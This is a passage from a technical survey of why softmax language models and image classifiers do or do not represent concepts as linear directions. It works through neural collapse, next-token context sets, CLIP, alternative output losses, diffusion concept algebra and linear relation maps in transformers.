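The penalty limits the average lead. For a given total squared length, the average lead is largest when each context vector equals its class vector. Equal leads then mean that w·w − w·w′ has the same value for every pair of different classes, with vectors w and w′. Swapping the classes shows that w and w′ must be equally long, so all the dot products between different class vectors are equal too. The class vectors therefore form a regular simplex, which is centred at zero because subtracting their average shortens them without changing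 any prediction.

Suppose a classifier has four labels: black cat, white cat, black dog and white dog. If colour and animal were each represented by a direction, the class vectors could form a square. The table below compares a square with a tetrahedron, the regular simplex for four classes. All vectors have squared length 5, and each image's context vector equals its class vector.

| Arrangement | Leads over the three wrong labels | Cross-entropy |
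|---|---|---|
| Square | 5, 5 and 10 | 0.0134 |
| Tetrahedron | 6.67, 6.67 and 6.67 | 0.0038 |

The average lead is the same, but the square has more of it over the label that differs in both colour and animal, where extra lead reduces the loss less. Cross-entropy is therefore lower for the arrangement in which neither colour nor animal has a shared direction.

This derivation uses only the labels, so in the ideal case all the classes would be equally far apart even if the cats looked much more like the dogs than like the trucks.

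### What happens to concepts in a simplex

In the tetrahedron, the difference between the two cat vectors is perpendicular to the difference between the two dog vectors. No change of coordinates can make these differences parallel, so the absence of a shared colour direction doesn't depend on the choice of inner product. The cosine of −1/(K − 1) does depend on that choice, and the softmax formula alone can't explain its value. In the derivation, the penalty on lengths selects the coordinates.

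Given a picture of a black cat, a fully collapsed classifier assigns equal probability to "black dog" and "white dog", although "black dog" would be the more sensible mistake.

A linear probe can still succeed, because a linear function can separate the corners of a simplex into any two groups. With ten classes, a probe can separate animals from vehicles, but it can separate an arbitrary five classes from the other five just as well. A probe's success on a property that depends only on the class is therefore poor evidence of a concept direction.

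Properties that vary within a class can be lost. If every picture of a cat has the same context vector, no probe can tell where in the picture the cat is. In real networks, context vectors still vary within a class, especially on new images. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) shows that collapse doesn't occur on the CIFAR-10 test images for a ResNet18, a common image network. It also describes settings in which more collapse on the training images goes with worse performance on new images or other tasks. Losing information that varies within a class could be one reason.

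In most of the original experiments, test accuracy improved when training continued after training error first reached zero. The median change by the end of training was a gain of 0.35 percentage points. But on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, accuracy fell by 1.0 points for one type of network and 2.7 for another.

### Partial collapse in language models

*Linguistic Collapse* (Wu and Papyan, 2024) points out that language models don't meet the conditions under which researchers expect neural collapse. A simplex in d dimensions has room for at most d + 1 classes, and vocabularies are far larger. Some tokens are also much more common than others. Language models never approach zero error, because the same context can have several continuations and the models usually make only a few passes through their training text.

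Wu and Papyan tested how much of the pattern appears in language models by training 230 of them on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The same words can be followed by different tokens in these stories. For example, more than half begin with "Once upon a time", but a comma follows in only about three-quarters of those. The models had between 3.4 and 205 million parameters, a vocabulary of 29,233 tokens, and output dimensions from 64 to 1,024. For each token, Wu and Papyan averaged the context vectors over all the positions where that token came next, and used this average in place of a class mean.

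Larger models and longer training brought several properties closer to collapse. Context vectors with the same next token varied less relative to the distances between the means. The means spread out more evenly over a sphere, and the token with the nearest mean was more often the model's own top prediction. However, the means didn't line up with the token vectors, and larger models were hardly better. Therefore, not every softmax model develops the match between class means and class vectors found in image classifiers.

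The average cosine between the means fell to about 0.001, but this is weak evidence of symmetry. Any K equally long vectors that add up to zero have an average cosine of −1/(K − 1), which is almost zero for 29,233 tokens. The variation in the cosines is more informative. Wu and Papyan found that the standard deviation of the cosines divided by their average grew with model size, and suggest that the similarity became concentrated in particular pairs of tokens. But this ratio could also have grown because the average approached zero.

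They also trained 21 copies of one small model with the training data in different orders. Five of seven measures of collapse were significantly correlated with the loss on new text. Three remained significant after a strict correction for testing seven measures: how evenly the means spread out, how often the nearest mean gave the same prediction as the model, and how well the means matched the token vectors.

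These results don't show whether concepts are directions, because none of the measures compares queen − king with woman − man. Token means can spread evenly and still have parallel differences, just as four points spread evenly around a circle form a square, whose opposite sides are parallel.

### Which tokens can follow which contexts

Zhao and colleagues explain how the text can break the symmetry. For a given context, they consider the set of tokens that follow it at least once in the training data. As in the earlier max-margin argument, training keeps lowering the logits of all other tokens relative to those in the set, while the log-odds within the set settle at finite values that match the observed frequencies.

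The part that keeps growing eventually determines the directions of the vectors. This part depends on which tokens can follow each context but not on how often they do. Two contexts with the same set of possible next tokens therefore end up with context vectors in the same direction, even if the tokens' probabilities differ. The vectors still differ by finite amounts, which keep the probabilities correct.

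To approximate the token vectors, Zhao and colleagues make a table with a row for each token and a column for each context. An entry is 1 if the token can follow the context and 0 if it can't. They then subtract each column's average. Suppose the vocabulary is king, queen, man and woman, and each of four contexts allows two of the words.

| Token | "king" or "queen" | "man" or "woman" | "king" or "man" | "queen" or "woman" |
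|---|---|---|---|---|
| king | ½ | −½ | ½ | −½ |
| queen | ½ | −½ | −½ | ½ |
| man | −½ | ½ | ½ | −½ |
| woman | −½ | ½ | −½ | ½ |

Subtracting the rows gives (0, 0, −1, 1) for both queen − king and woman − man, so gender is a direction. (The table passes a test in the paper for when the approximation is exact.)

Adding a context that allows "king" or "woman" and another that allows "queen" or "man" changes the two differences to (0, 0, −1, 1, −1, 1) and (0, 0, −1, 1, 1, −1), which are at right angles. Every pair of words now shares exactly one context, so nothing in the data distinguishes same-gender pairs from other pairs, and the token vectors form a tetrahedron.

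Zhao and colleagues prove more generally that, for any k, the token vectors form a regular simplex if every possible set of k tokens occurs after exactly one context. Concept directions therefore require some tokens to share contexts more often than others, in a pattern that follows the concept, and not just several valid next tokens per context.

The theory was tested on a four-layer transformer with d = 128, trained on simplified TinyStories text with 104 tokens and about 400 distinct contexts. Training stopped when the loss was within about 0.0001 of its theoretical minimum. The cosines between the model's vectors closely followed the predicted pattern. Verbs such as "go", "eat" and "sing" had similar vectors, as did the contexts "boy named Timmy. Timmy" and "kid called Lilly. She". A 12-layer model trained on 100 ordinary TinyStories texts also followed the approximation.

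In these small models, d is larger than the vocabulary, as the theory requires. Large language models have far fewer dimensions than tokens and don't get nearly as close to the minimum loss, so the predictions may not hold exactly for them.

A follow-up, *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2025), looks for concepts in the same table. It uses the table's singular vectors, the independent patterns that add up to the table, starting with the strongest. In an artificial dataset of sentences about organisms, the strongest pattern separates animals from plants, and the next helps separate mammals from other animals.

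The results were less tidy on real text. In two collections with 1,000 tokens and 10,000 contexts each, single patterns generally had no recognisable meaning. Zhao and Thrampoulidis found recognisable groups, such as past-tense verbs and proper names, only when they selected tokens by the signs of their values on five to seven patterns at once. They found meaningful groups in GPT-2's token vectors in a similar way. This is good evidence that the vectors reflect meaning, but it supports treating concepts as regions of the space more than as single directions.

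### Linear factors in image classifiers

Vision models have linear structure too, despite neural collapse. Since at least 2014, researchers have reused trained image networks for other tasks by fitting a new linear layer to their context vectors. This works only if the vectors linearly encode information beyond the original class labels.

Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues try to explain this in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024). They assume that every image comes from a point z on a sphere, whose position encodes factors such as colour and location. Each class c has a central vector v(c) on the sphere, and the density of its images at z is proportional to exp(κ z·v(c)), where κ controls how tightly the class clusters around v(c). An unknown function turns each z into an image, and different points always give different images.

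If the classes are equally common, Bayes' rule gives the true log-odds of class c against class c′:

log [p(c|x) / p(c′|x)] = κ z·(v(c) − v(c′))

This is the log-odds identity with the true factors z as the context vector. A classifier that predicts the correct probabilities is therefore distribution-equivalent to a softmax model that uses z. If the differences between the class centres span the space, the classifier's context vectors must be a linear transformation of z, by the matrix argument for equivalent models.

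Reizinger and colleagues prove their result for DIET, a training method that gives every training image its own label, and then extend it to ordinary classification. Because of the spanning condition, classification with ten classes can recover at most nine dimensions of z in this way.

The theorem relies heavily on the assumption about how images cluster, because this assumption makes the true log-odds linear in z. If one class consisted of two separate clusters, such as cars seen from the front and from the side, its log-odds would generally not be linear in z. The theorem would then give no reason to expect a linear representation of the factors.

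The theorem also seems to contradict neural collapse, since it requires context vectors to vary within a class. The difference lies in the probabilities that the classifier has to produce. Suppose three class centres are evenly spaced around a circle and κ is 2. Two images of class 1 could then have these correct probabilities:

| Position of the image | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
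| At the centre of class 1 | 0.91 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 30 degrees towards class 2 | 0.83 | 0.15 | 0.03 |

A classifier with the correct probabilities must give the two images different context vectors. But if the training set labels both images as class 1 and the classifier becomes certain of those labels, it can give both the same vector. A classifier can learn the correct probabilities from one-hot labels, which put all the probability on one class, if it sees enough images from overlapping classes. But it can memorise the labels instead if it trains for a long time on a limited set of images.

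Reizinger and colleagues found that simple classifiers recovered the factors behind the data up to a linear transformation, both on simulated data that met the theory's assumptions and on DisLib, a benchmark of images with known factors. Linear functions could also predict proxies for such factors from the context vectors of classifiers trained on ImageNet. The labels didn't have to be meaningful for this to work. The ImageNet result is weaker support for the theory, because nobody knows the true factors behind a photograph or whether they follow the assumed distribution.

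Some visual factors are hard to represent as directions. Reizinger and colleagues note that the orientation of a rotating object returns to its starting point, so it needs a curved representation, much like the days of the week. Lee and colleagues also list a 2025 finding by Walker and others that DINOv2, an image model trained without labels, represents handwritten digits by their closeness to central points instead of by directions. Walker and others found the same kind of representation for the word "an" in a language model, GPT-2 Large.

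### Combining words in CLIP

CLIP computes its class vectors from captions, and the captions for different classes can share words. "A red bike" and "a red house" both contain "red", whereas an ordinary classifier starts with an unrelated vector for each label.

The framework of Trager and colleagues can be used to compare the two cases. Suppose the captions combine 10 colours with 20 objects. If each caption vector is the sum of a colour vector and an object vector, all 200 vectors fit into 9 + 19 = 28 dimensions around their mean. If colour and object can interact in any way, the vectors generally form a 199-dimensional simplex. In the most symmetric case, a regular simplex as in neural collapse, interactions between colour and object would occupy 171 of the 199 dimensions and account for 86% of the vectors' squared distance from their mean.

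The caption vectors are exact sums if colour and object are independent given every image. Trager and colleagues show that this independence only needs to hold for a set of images whose vectors span the space. In a model with 512 dimensions, 512 suitable images would therefore guarantee independence for every other image.

The theorem gives the condition for additive captions but doesn't show that CLIP meets it. The steering experiments on MetaCLIP-2, a related model, found usable directions for colours and for dog versus cat. These results are evidence of shared directions, but not of exact sums.

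CLIP is trained to pick each image's own caption from a batch, so, like an ordinary classifier, it has one correct answer per example. If its caption vectors are approximately additive, then having a single correct answer can't be what prevents concept directions in ordinary classifiers. CLIP's text network has to compute vectors for millions of captions from the same words, which may favour additive vectors. It also means that training can't place every vector freely, as the simplex derivation assumes it can.

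### Separating the possible causes

An image classifier and a language model differ in several ways, so comparing them doesn't show which difference matters. Some studies have changed one condition at a time.

To study large numbers of classes, researchers have kept the number of classes fixed and greatly reduced the dimension d. According to Wu and Papyan, the class means then tend to spread evenly over a sphere. This can make differences between class means parallel without making them meaningful. For example, four classes in two dimensions form a square, but one-hot labels don't determine which class goes in which corner. If the classes are king, queen, man and woman, there are three ways to pair them at opposite corners, and queen − king points the same way as woman − man in only one of them.

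Unequal class sizes also break the symmetry. Fang and others found in 2021 that when some classes have far fewer examples than others, the vectors of the rare classes can merge, which is called minority collapse. Zhao and Thrampoulidis trained a model with one-hot labels on two common and two rare classes, and it learned to separate the common classes first and the rare ones later. The strongest patterns in such data reflect how frequent the classes are, and swapping the names of two equally common classes would not change them.

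The pattern of shared contexts is a better candidate, because a model can learn from it which differences belong together. The small transformers that Trager and colleagues trained on pairs of numbers differed only in their data, so their results also point to the data. But none of these experiments isolates the cause of concept directions in a realistic image classifier.

A direct test could train the same image network on the same pictures of black and white cats and dogs, and change only the labels. For a black cat, the three versions might be:

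| Type of label | Black cat | White cat | Black dog | White dog | Predicted angle between the colour differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One correct label | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90° |
| Uncertainty spread evenly | 0.81 | 0.063 | 0.063 | 0.063 | 90° |
| Colour and animal independent | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0° |

The predictions assume that the network fits the labels as closely as it can, with a very small penalty on the lengths of its vectors. The last two versions use the same softmax formula, pictures, number of classes and probability for the correct label. They differ only in how they divide the remaining probability among the other labels. If the colour differences became parallel only with the last version, the cause would be the relations between the labels.

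## Models whose output is not a softmax

If models represented concepts linearly only because of the softmax formula, models with a different output should lack concept directions. Researchers have trained many such models, but mostly to improve accuracy or speed, so few provide a clean test.

### Squared error

A classifier without softmax can use squared error to train its scores f(x)·g(y) + b(y) toward 1 for the correct label and 0 for every other label. The scores are still linear in the context vector, their table still has rank at most d (d + 1 with biases), and the change of coordinates by A still leaves every score unchanged. But adding a fixed vector to all the class vectors now changes the predictions, and adding two context vectors no longer multiplies their distributions.

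Han, Papyan and Donoho (2022), in *Neural Collapse Under MSE Loss*, trained three types of network with squared error on five image datasets and observed all four trends of neural collapse. They left out CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, where squared error needs an extra rescaling.

*Are All Losses Created Equal* (Zhou, You and colleagues, 2022) concludes that cross-entropy, two of its variants and squared error all lead to the same training features, up to a rotation, if the network is large enough and training converges. The proof treats the context vectors as free variables, as the earlier derivation of the simplex did. *On the Optimization Landscape of Neural Collapse under MSE Loss* (2022) makes the same simplification and shows that squared error has no other minima in which training could get stuck. *Neural Collapse beyond the Unconstrained Features Model* (Wu and Mondelli, 2025) proves without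 this simplification that the features of images in the same class still converge to a point in a three-layer network.

Softmax isn't needed because the geometry comes from the labels. Each example has a target of 1 for the correct label and 0 for every other label, so all wrong labels have the same target. If the biases absorb the average target, 1/K, the smallest class vectors that reproduce the remainder form a simplex, while without biases the smallest class vectors are all perpendicular. In both cases, the black and white cats and dogs in the earlier example have no shared colour direction.

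The choice of loss matters more when several labels are possible. A squared-error model has the lowest loss when its scores equal the label probabilities, whereas a softmax model's logits follow the log probabilities. The table shows the two earlier contexts in which gender and royalty were independent.

| Context | Female : male, in both word pairs | p(queen) − p(king) | p(woman) − p(man) |
|---|---|---|---|
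| Female 0.8, royal 0.3 | 4 : 1 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Female 0.2, royal 0.4 | 1 : 4 | −0.24 | −0.36 |

The odds match in both contexts, so an accurate softmax model has equal token differences if its context vectors span the space. The differences in probability are not proportional, since 0.18/0.42 is 0.43 and 0.24/0.36 is 0.67. An accurate squared-error model without biases therefore can't have parallel differences for these words. Biases could compensate for the mismatch in two contexts, but not in general. This fits the earlier finding that word vectors fitted to raw co-occurrence ratios do worse on analogies than vectors fitted to their logarithms.

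### A separate probability for each label

A sigmoid output gives each label its own yes-or-no probability:

p(y|x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−f(x)·g(y) − b(y)))

When a model uses a separate sigmoid for each token y, the tokens' probabilities don't have to add up to 1. The log-odds of "yes" against "no" for y are f(x)·g(y) + b(y), so adding v to a context vector changes them by v·g(y) in every context. The coordinates are still arbitrary, but adding a fixed vector to all the token vectors now generally changes the probabilities, unlike in a softmax model.

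*BCE vs. CE in Deep Feature Learning* (Li, Xiao and Shen, 2025) proves that binary cross-entropy also leads to a regular simplex when the classes are balanced and d is at least K − 1. The main difference is that adding the same number to every bias has no effect under softmax, whereas under a sigmoid only one value minimizes the loss.

Experiments agree with the theorem. *Comparing Classification and Feature Learning by Analyzing Their Loss Functions* (2026) reports that four types of network approached neural collapse on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10, with either a sigmoid or a softmax output. On the harder CIFAR-100, networks approached it when trained with AdamW but not with SGD, and the training algorithm mattered more than the choice of output.

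*Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* (Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023) introduced SigLIP, an image–text model with a sigmoid output. SigLIP takes the same dot product as CLIP, multiplies it by a learned scale and adds a learned bias. The sigmoid of the result is the probability that the image and caption belong together. With the same training data, SigLIP was more accurate than a softmax version of CLIP when batches were small, and the gap closed as batch size grew. These accuracy results don't show whether the two models have the same concept directions.

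There is reason to expect similar directions. In a batch of N pairs, each image is paired with one matching caption and N − 1 others, so the best possible logit for a pair is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the image and the caption, minus log(N − 1). The best possible scores in CLIP and word2vec also equal the PMI up to a constant, and word2vec shows analogies even though it is trained without a full softmax.

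SigLIP is also a weak test because users often apply a softmax to its scores. *BiCLIP* (2026) explains that this is typical when SigLIP is used to choose between class names. The shared bias then cancels, and the output has the same form as CLIP's.

### Distances instead of dot products

Baek, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Harmonic Loss Trains Interpretable AI Models*, make a more radical change. They compute the distance D(x, y) between the context vector f(x) and the token vector g(y), and set

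p(y|x) = D(x, y)⁻ⁿ / Σ D(x, y′)⁻ⁿ

where the sum runs over all tokens and n is a fixed exponent. The nearest token is the most likely one. The log-odds of y against y′ are n·log[D(x, y′)/D(x, y)], which is not a linear function of the context vector.

Most of the earlier rules fail for this output. A token at the centre of a square of other tokens can be the most probable, because the context vector can lie exactly on top of it. Stretching the space changes the distances and therefore the predictions, so angles are less arbitrary than under softmax. Training also has a finite target, since a token's probability approaches 1 as the distance to it approaches zero.

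Parallel differences also no longer correspond to independence. Suppose king is at (0, 1), queen at (1, 1), man at (0, 0) and woman at (1, 0), with a context vector at (0.9, 0.9) and n = 2. The odds of "queen" against "king" are then 41 to 1, but the odds of "woman" against "man" are only about 2 to 1. Under softmax, these word vectors would make the two odds equal in every context.

The link still holds approximately if the token vectors are equally long and the context vector is almost equally far from all of them, because the logarithm of a distance is nearly linear over small changes in the distance. The approximation is rough for confident predictions, which require larger differences in distance. For example, with n = 28 and GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, a token gets a probability of 0.9 when all the other token vectors are 1.6 times as far from the context vector as its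 own.

Baek and colleagues compared this output with softmax on several small tasks. In one, a network was given three corners of a parallelogram on a 5 × 5 grid and had to predict the fourth. The harmonic networks almost always arranged their vectors for the points in a perfect flat grid, while the softmax networks produced distorted grids or used extra dimensions. For addition modulo 31, where the numbers wrap around, simple harmonic networks nearly always formed a circle, while the softmax versions often did not. Harmonic transformers formed circles about as often as ordinary ones, but the circle accounted for more of the variation in their vectors.

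They also trained a harmonic and a softmax version of GPT-2 small on web text, which reached similar final losses of 3.146 and 3.159. To test for analogies, they took word pairs from twelve relations, such as jump–jumped and fasten–fastened, and measured how far each set of four words was from forming a parallelogram. The harmonic model came closer on all twelve relations.

This result is hard to interpret. The harmonic model also had a maximum learning rate ten times higher and a shorter warm-up, so the output may not explain the whole difference. Baek and colleagues measured the parallelograms in only two principal components, which can miss mismatches in the other 766 dimensions. They also divided the errors by the spread of the whole vocabulary, so four words that lie close together score well even if they don't form a parallelogram. *Rethinking the Harmonic Loss via Non-Euclidean Distance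 Layers* (2026), which tests other distances, describes research on this loss as limited in scope so far.

### Mixtures of softmaxes

*Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* proposed an output that keeps the dot products but averages several softmax distributions. The network computes K context vectors for each text, together with weights πₖ(x) that add up to 1:

p(y|x) = Σₖ πₖ(x) · exp(fₖ(x)·g(y)) / Zₖ(x)

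Each distribution in the mixture obeys the softmax rules, but the average generally doesn't, because the logarithm of a sum is not a sum of logarithms. On a news corpus with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the log-probabilities of an ordinary softmax model with d = 400 had rank 400, while those of a mixture of 15 softmaxes with d = 280 had rank 9,981. Averaging the context vectors before a single softmax gave a rank of 280, since the average is another context vector.

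A mixture of softmaxes can have exact parallel differences and still make predictions that a single softmax with those differences could not. In the earlier sentence about a jester who must choose between bowing to the king and to the woman, one context vector can favour "king" and the other "woman". Averaging the two resulting distributions gives each word nearly half the probability, even if king, queen, woman and man form a perfect square. Mixtures therefore remove one disadvantage of parallel differences, but we can't tell from the measured ranks whether mixture models have more parallel differences.

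In a mixture of softmaxes, a token whose embedding lies inside the convex hull of the other tokens' embeddings still can't be the most probable. The exponential function is convex, so in each softmax the token's probability is at most a weighted average of the probabilities of the tokens at the hull's corners. The weights are the same in every softmax, so this bound also holds for the mixture. The increasing function that Ganea and colleagues apply to the logits has the same limitation because it preserves their order.

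### Image generators and models without labels

Diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion generate a picture by starting with random noise and removing it step by step, rather than by choosing from a list of tokens. At each step, the network estimates the score, here the gradient of log p(y|x) with respect to the picture y, where x is the prompt. The score shows which small changes would make the picture fit the prompt better.

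Suppose a picture has two pixels, and the prompt sets their average brightness to a and b. If the pixels' actual brightnesses, y₁ and y₂, vary independently around these averages with variance 1, the score is (a − y₁, b − y₂). Changing a moves the score along the first coordinate, whatever b is.

*Concept Algebra for (Score-Based) Text-Controlled Generative Models* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2023) proves a general version. It assumes that a picture can be split into a part that depends on one concept, a part that depends on the other and a remainder that depends on neither. The probability density is then a product, so its logarithm and the gradient of that logarithm (the score) are both sums. Sex and species don't meet this condition, because male deer have antlers and men don't, and editing the score failed in this case.

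To edit a concept, the method estimates the concept's directions from the scores for prompts such as "a man" and "a woman", then replaces only the part of the original score that lies along those directions. Ten raters judged pictures of 49 unlikely combinations, such as a nuclear power plant in a Baroque painting. They preferred this method 48% of the time, compared with 16% for asking for the combination directly and 16% for adding the scores. Averaging the scores for "a male nurse" and "a female nurse" produced androgynous figures.

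This is good evidence that concepts can be additive without a softmax. However, the network computes a new score for each noisy image, and the concept's directions can change from one image to the next, so the result is weaker than finding a fixed direction in a model's context vectors.

Some models that learn from images without labels still use a softmax during training. DINOv2, for example, uses one over categories that it learns itself. A masked autoencoder would be a better test, because it learns to fill in hidden patches of an image, usually with a squared-error loss.

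### The exponential-family conjecture

Wang and colleagues argue that concept directions come from the structure of probability, independent of any particular architecture. In a reply to a reviewer, Victor Veitch and his co-authors added a "very speculative" idea about how this might apply to networks with ordinary context vectors. Such models often learn by maximising the likelihood of an exponential family, a class of distributions with the form

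p(y|x) = h(y) · exp(f(x)·T(y) − A(f(x)))

Here T(y) is a vector that depends only on the output, h(y) is a weight that doesn't depend on the context, and A makes the probabilities add up to 1. Softmax is the case where T(y) is the token vector and h(y) is 1. A sigmoid output and a normal distribution with fixed variance also have this form. For the normal distribution, maximising the likelihood means minimising the squared error.

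The conjecture is plausible because f(x) enters the log-probability linearly. The earlier argument for additive context vectors therefore extends from softmax to any exponential family, but it still requires data for which the log-probabilities are additive.

An exponential family isn't enough to guarantee concept directions, because softmax and sigmoid classifiers trained on one-hot labels can lose them through neural collapse. It also matters whether the family suits the data. Squared error corresponds to a normal distribution, which describes a 0-or-1 label poorly, and the scores then follow probabilities instead of log-probabilities. In a diffusion model, squared error does lead to additive scores, because the average noise the network learns to predict is proportional to the gradient of a log-probability.

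Linear structure may not require an exponential family either. The harmonic output isn't an exponential family in f(x), yet small harmonic networks learned cleaner grids than softmax networks did.

### Does the output matter, or only the data?

These results could mean that linear structure needs some dot-product or additive output, of which softmax is only one example, or that it comes from the data whatever the output. Neural collapse is consistent with both explanations, since the softmax, sigmoid and squared-error classifiers all use dot products. The other comparisons vary in how much they change.

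| Comparison | What differs | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid and softmax image classifiers | Output and its loss | Neural collapse |
| SigLIP and CLIP on the same data | Output and its loss | Accuracy |
| Harmonic and softmax networks on small tasks | Output | Grids and circles |
| Harmonic and softmax GPT-2 | Output, learning rate and warm-up | Parallelograms |
| Stable Diffusion and language models | Data, network, output and loss | Whether concepts add |

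The harmonic grids are the best evidence that linear structure comes from the data, because the parallelograms were in the task and the networks learned them without dot products. But the output also matters, since independent attributes give an accurate softmax model parallel differences and generally rule them out in an accurate squared-error model. The only comparison in the table that looks for concept directions in models of ordinary text is between the two GPT-2 models, which differ in training settings as well as output.

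## Linear relations across longer continuations

An image classifier makes one prediction per image, but a language model can read a text s, predict the next token, then read a few more words q and predict again. This gives two context vectors, f(s) for s and f(s+q) for s followed by q. For concepts that show up in answers to questions, the important relation is the one between these two vectors.

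The softmax formula turns each context vector into next-token probabilities, but it does not relate a text's vector to the vector of its continuation. Suppose four texts have the context vectors (0, 0), (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and when the same question is added to each, the model answers "yes" after the first two and "no" after the other two. No affine function (a linear function plus a constant) of these vectors can be positive for the "yes" texts and negative for the "no" texts, because its values at (0, 0) and (1, 1) must have the same sum as its values at (1, 0) and (0, 1). A deep network can easily compute such answers, and the softmax formula still holds for all eight texts, with and without the question.

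A more basic obstacle is that the vector f(s) only has to contain what the model needs to predict the next token. If two texts have identical next-token probabilities and the token differences span all d dimensions, their context vectors must be equal. But if one text is about France and the other about Italy, a question about the country would need different answers, and no function of f(s) alone, linear or otherwise, could provide them. A transformer can still answer correctly because it also uses the inner-layer vectors of all earlier tokens when it reads the question.

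### How a linear query gives a linear probe

Marconato and colleagues adapted relational linearity from Paccanaro and Hinton, who proposed in 2001 treating a relation as a matrix. For a query q, it requires a matrix A and a vector a such that, for every text s,

f(s+q) = A f(s) + a

(Their definition requires this only in the directions that distinguish the relevant answers.)

Let q be "Is the text written in English?" and let w be g(yes) − g(no). By the log-odds identity, the log-odds of "yes" against "no" after the question are

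f(s+q)·w = f(s)·Aᵀw + a·w

The right side is a linear probe on the text's vector before the model has seen the question. Its weights are Aᵀw and its constant is a·w. For example, let A have rows (1, −1) and (0, 1), let a be (0.5, 0) and let w be (2, 0). The probe's weights are then (2, −2) and its constant is 1. The probe gives a text with the vector (3, 1) a score of 5. Applying the map first gives (2.5, 1), whose dot product with w is also 5.

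The probe gives the model's answer, which may be wrong and may also be related to the model's choice of words. For example, if Aᵀw points along g(Rome) − g(Roma), a text that makes the English name more likely than the Italian one also makes "yes" more likely after the question.

Some queries have relational linearity for trivial reasons. After "Whatever follows reply with 42", the answer doesn't depend on the text, so A can be zero. A useful test also needs texts that weren't used to fit the map. The earlier theorem about equivalent models doesn't establish whether any real model has relational linearity.

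### Maps from subjects to objects

The best-known evidence comes from *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2023), which looked for maps from a subject such as "Miles Davis" to an object such as "trumpet". The input was the subject's vector at an inner layer, and the output was the final vector after "Miles Davis plays the". This is easier than predicting f(s+q) from f(s), because an inner vector can contain facts that the next token doesn't depend on.

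They estimated each map from the network's derivatives, which describe how a small change in the subject's vector changes the final vector. They averaged these derivatives over eight examples of a relation and multiplied the result by a constant, because the derivatives underestimated the size of the changes. *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) points out that this method requires a relation to be differentiable, but not linear. The evidence for linearity is that a map also works on subjects that weren't used to estimate it.

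The main tests covered 47 relations in GPT-J, using the about 5,500 facts, out of roughly 11,000, that the model predicted correctly. For 48% of the relations, the map gave the same first token as the full model for most subjects. It did poorly on others, such as a company's chief executive or the tool for a task, even though GPT-J predicted these facts correctly. The failure on chief executives agrees with the later results of Merullo and others.

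Adding the same vector to every subject worked much worse than the affine map. These relations therefore differ from the one linking king to queen and man to woman, where one shift fits every pair.

It is less clear what the maps compute. Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025), in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, applied the map for each relation to the subjects of every other relation. Some maps gave the correct answer more than 70% of the time on a relation they weren't made for. For instance, the map for the gender associated with an occupation and the map for the gender associated with a university degree were partly interchangeable. A map for a word's first letter also worked on superlatives, probably because a superlative such as "largest" often begins with the same token as its adjective.

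Christ and colleagues conclude that the maps extract broad properties, such as gender or country, that many relations share. This would explain why they could compress all 47 maps, which have 788 million parameters, into one model with fewer than one million and still get more accurate results than by compressing each map separately. On a larger set of 79 relations, however, the compressed maps were right for only 42% of new subjects on average, compared with 30% for always guessing the relation's most common answer.

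### From a city to its country

In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) applied the same approach to hierarchies, such as Osaka, Japan, Eastern Asia and Asia. They estimated a separate map for each level in each of five domains, using four Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Names could be several tokens long. They estimated the location maps from places in Europe, the Americas and Oceania, then tested them on places in Asia and Africa, branches the maps had not been estimated from.

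They inverted a map to get a direction for each parent, such as "part of Japan", then predicted the parent whose direction had the largest dot product with the child's vector. In a steering test, they subtracted the old parent's direction and added a new one at every layer. They counted the edit as a success if the new parent became more likely than the old one. The table compares the results for Llama 3.1 8B with those of an ordinary linear classifier.

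| Domain | Correct parent | Correct parent, linear classifier | Successful steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 68% | 55% | 67% |
| Research topics | 52% | 36% | 35% |
| People | 89% | 63% | 65% |
| Organizations | 93% | 72% | 57% |
| Organisms | 72% | 55% | 57% |

They used only examples that the model answered correctly in a multiple-choice test, so the errors don't simply come from missing knowledge.

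Reading a property from a vector sometimes succeeded much more often than steering the model's output with it. On examples that all four models knew, the method found the right parent for 80% of organisms in Qwen3 14B, but steering succeeded 12% of the time. Maps from one domain also often identified parents in another, but steering with them worked much less often, and almost never for some pairs of domains.

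Both scores were best when Sakata and colleagues kept about 150 to 250 of a map's strongest components, in models whose vectors have roughly 3,000 to 5,000 dimensions. The subspaces spanned by these components overlapped less between domains than within them. The number of components kept is only a rough guide to how many dimensions the hierarchy occupies. Inverting a map amplifies its weakest components, so removing them can improve the results even if they contain some information about the hierarchy.

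Sakata and colleagues also report that the sets of parent directions have similar shapes in all five domains, and that these shapes differ from those of sets of nouns in ordinary text. This comparison is less convincing, because the parent directions had been passed through an inverted map and averaged, while the nouns' vectors came straight from the model. The processing may account for some of the similarity.

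### A table of prompts and continuations

These studies test relations one at a time. In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty instead ask whether linear structure extends to arbitrary continuations, and they use only the model's outputs.

An extended logit matrix has a row for each prompt and a column for each pairing of a continuation with a possible next token. Each entry is the token's log-probability after the prompt and the continuation, minus the average log-probability of all tokens at that point. If the continuation is "The capital is" and the token is "Paris", the column shows how likely "Paris" is, relative to other tokens, after each prompt followed by those words. If the columns cover every possible continuation, each row contains everything needed to generate text from its prompt.

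The columns for any single continuation have rank at most d, by the next-token bound. But each continuation has its own set of context vectors, and the bound doesn't relate these sets to each other. Suppose d = 1 and the only tokens are "yes" and "no". Three prompts and three questions could give these log-odds of "yes":

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 2 | −2 | −2 |
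| Prompt 2 | −2 | 2 | −2 |
| Prompt 3 | −2 | −2 | 2 |

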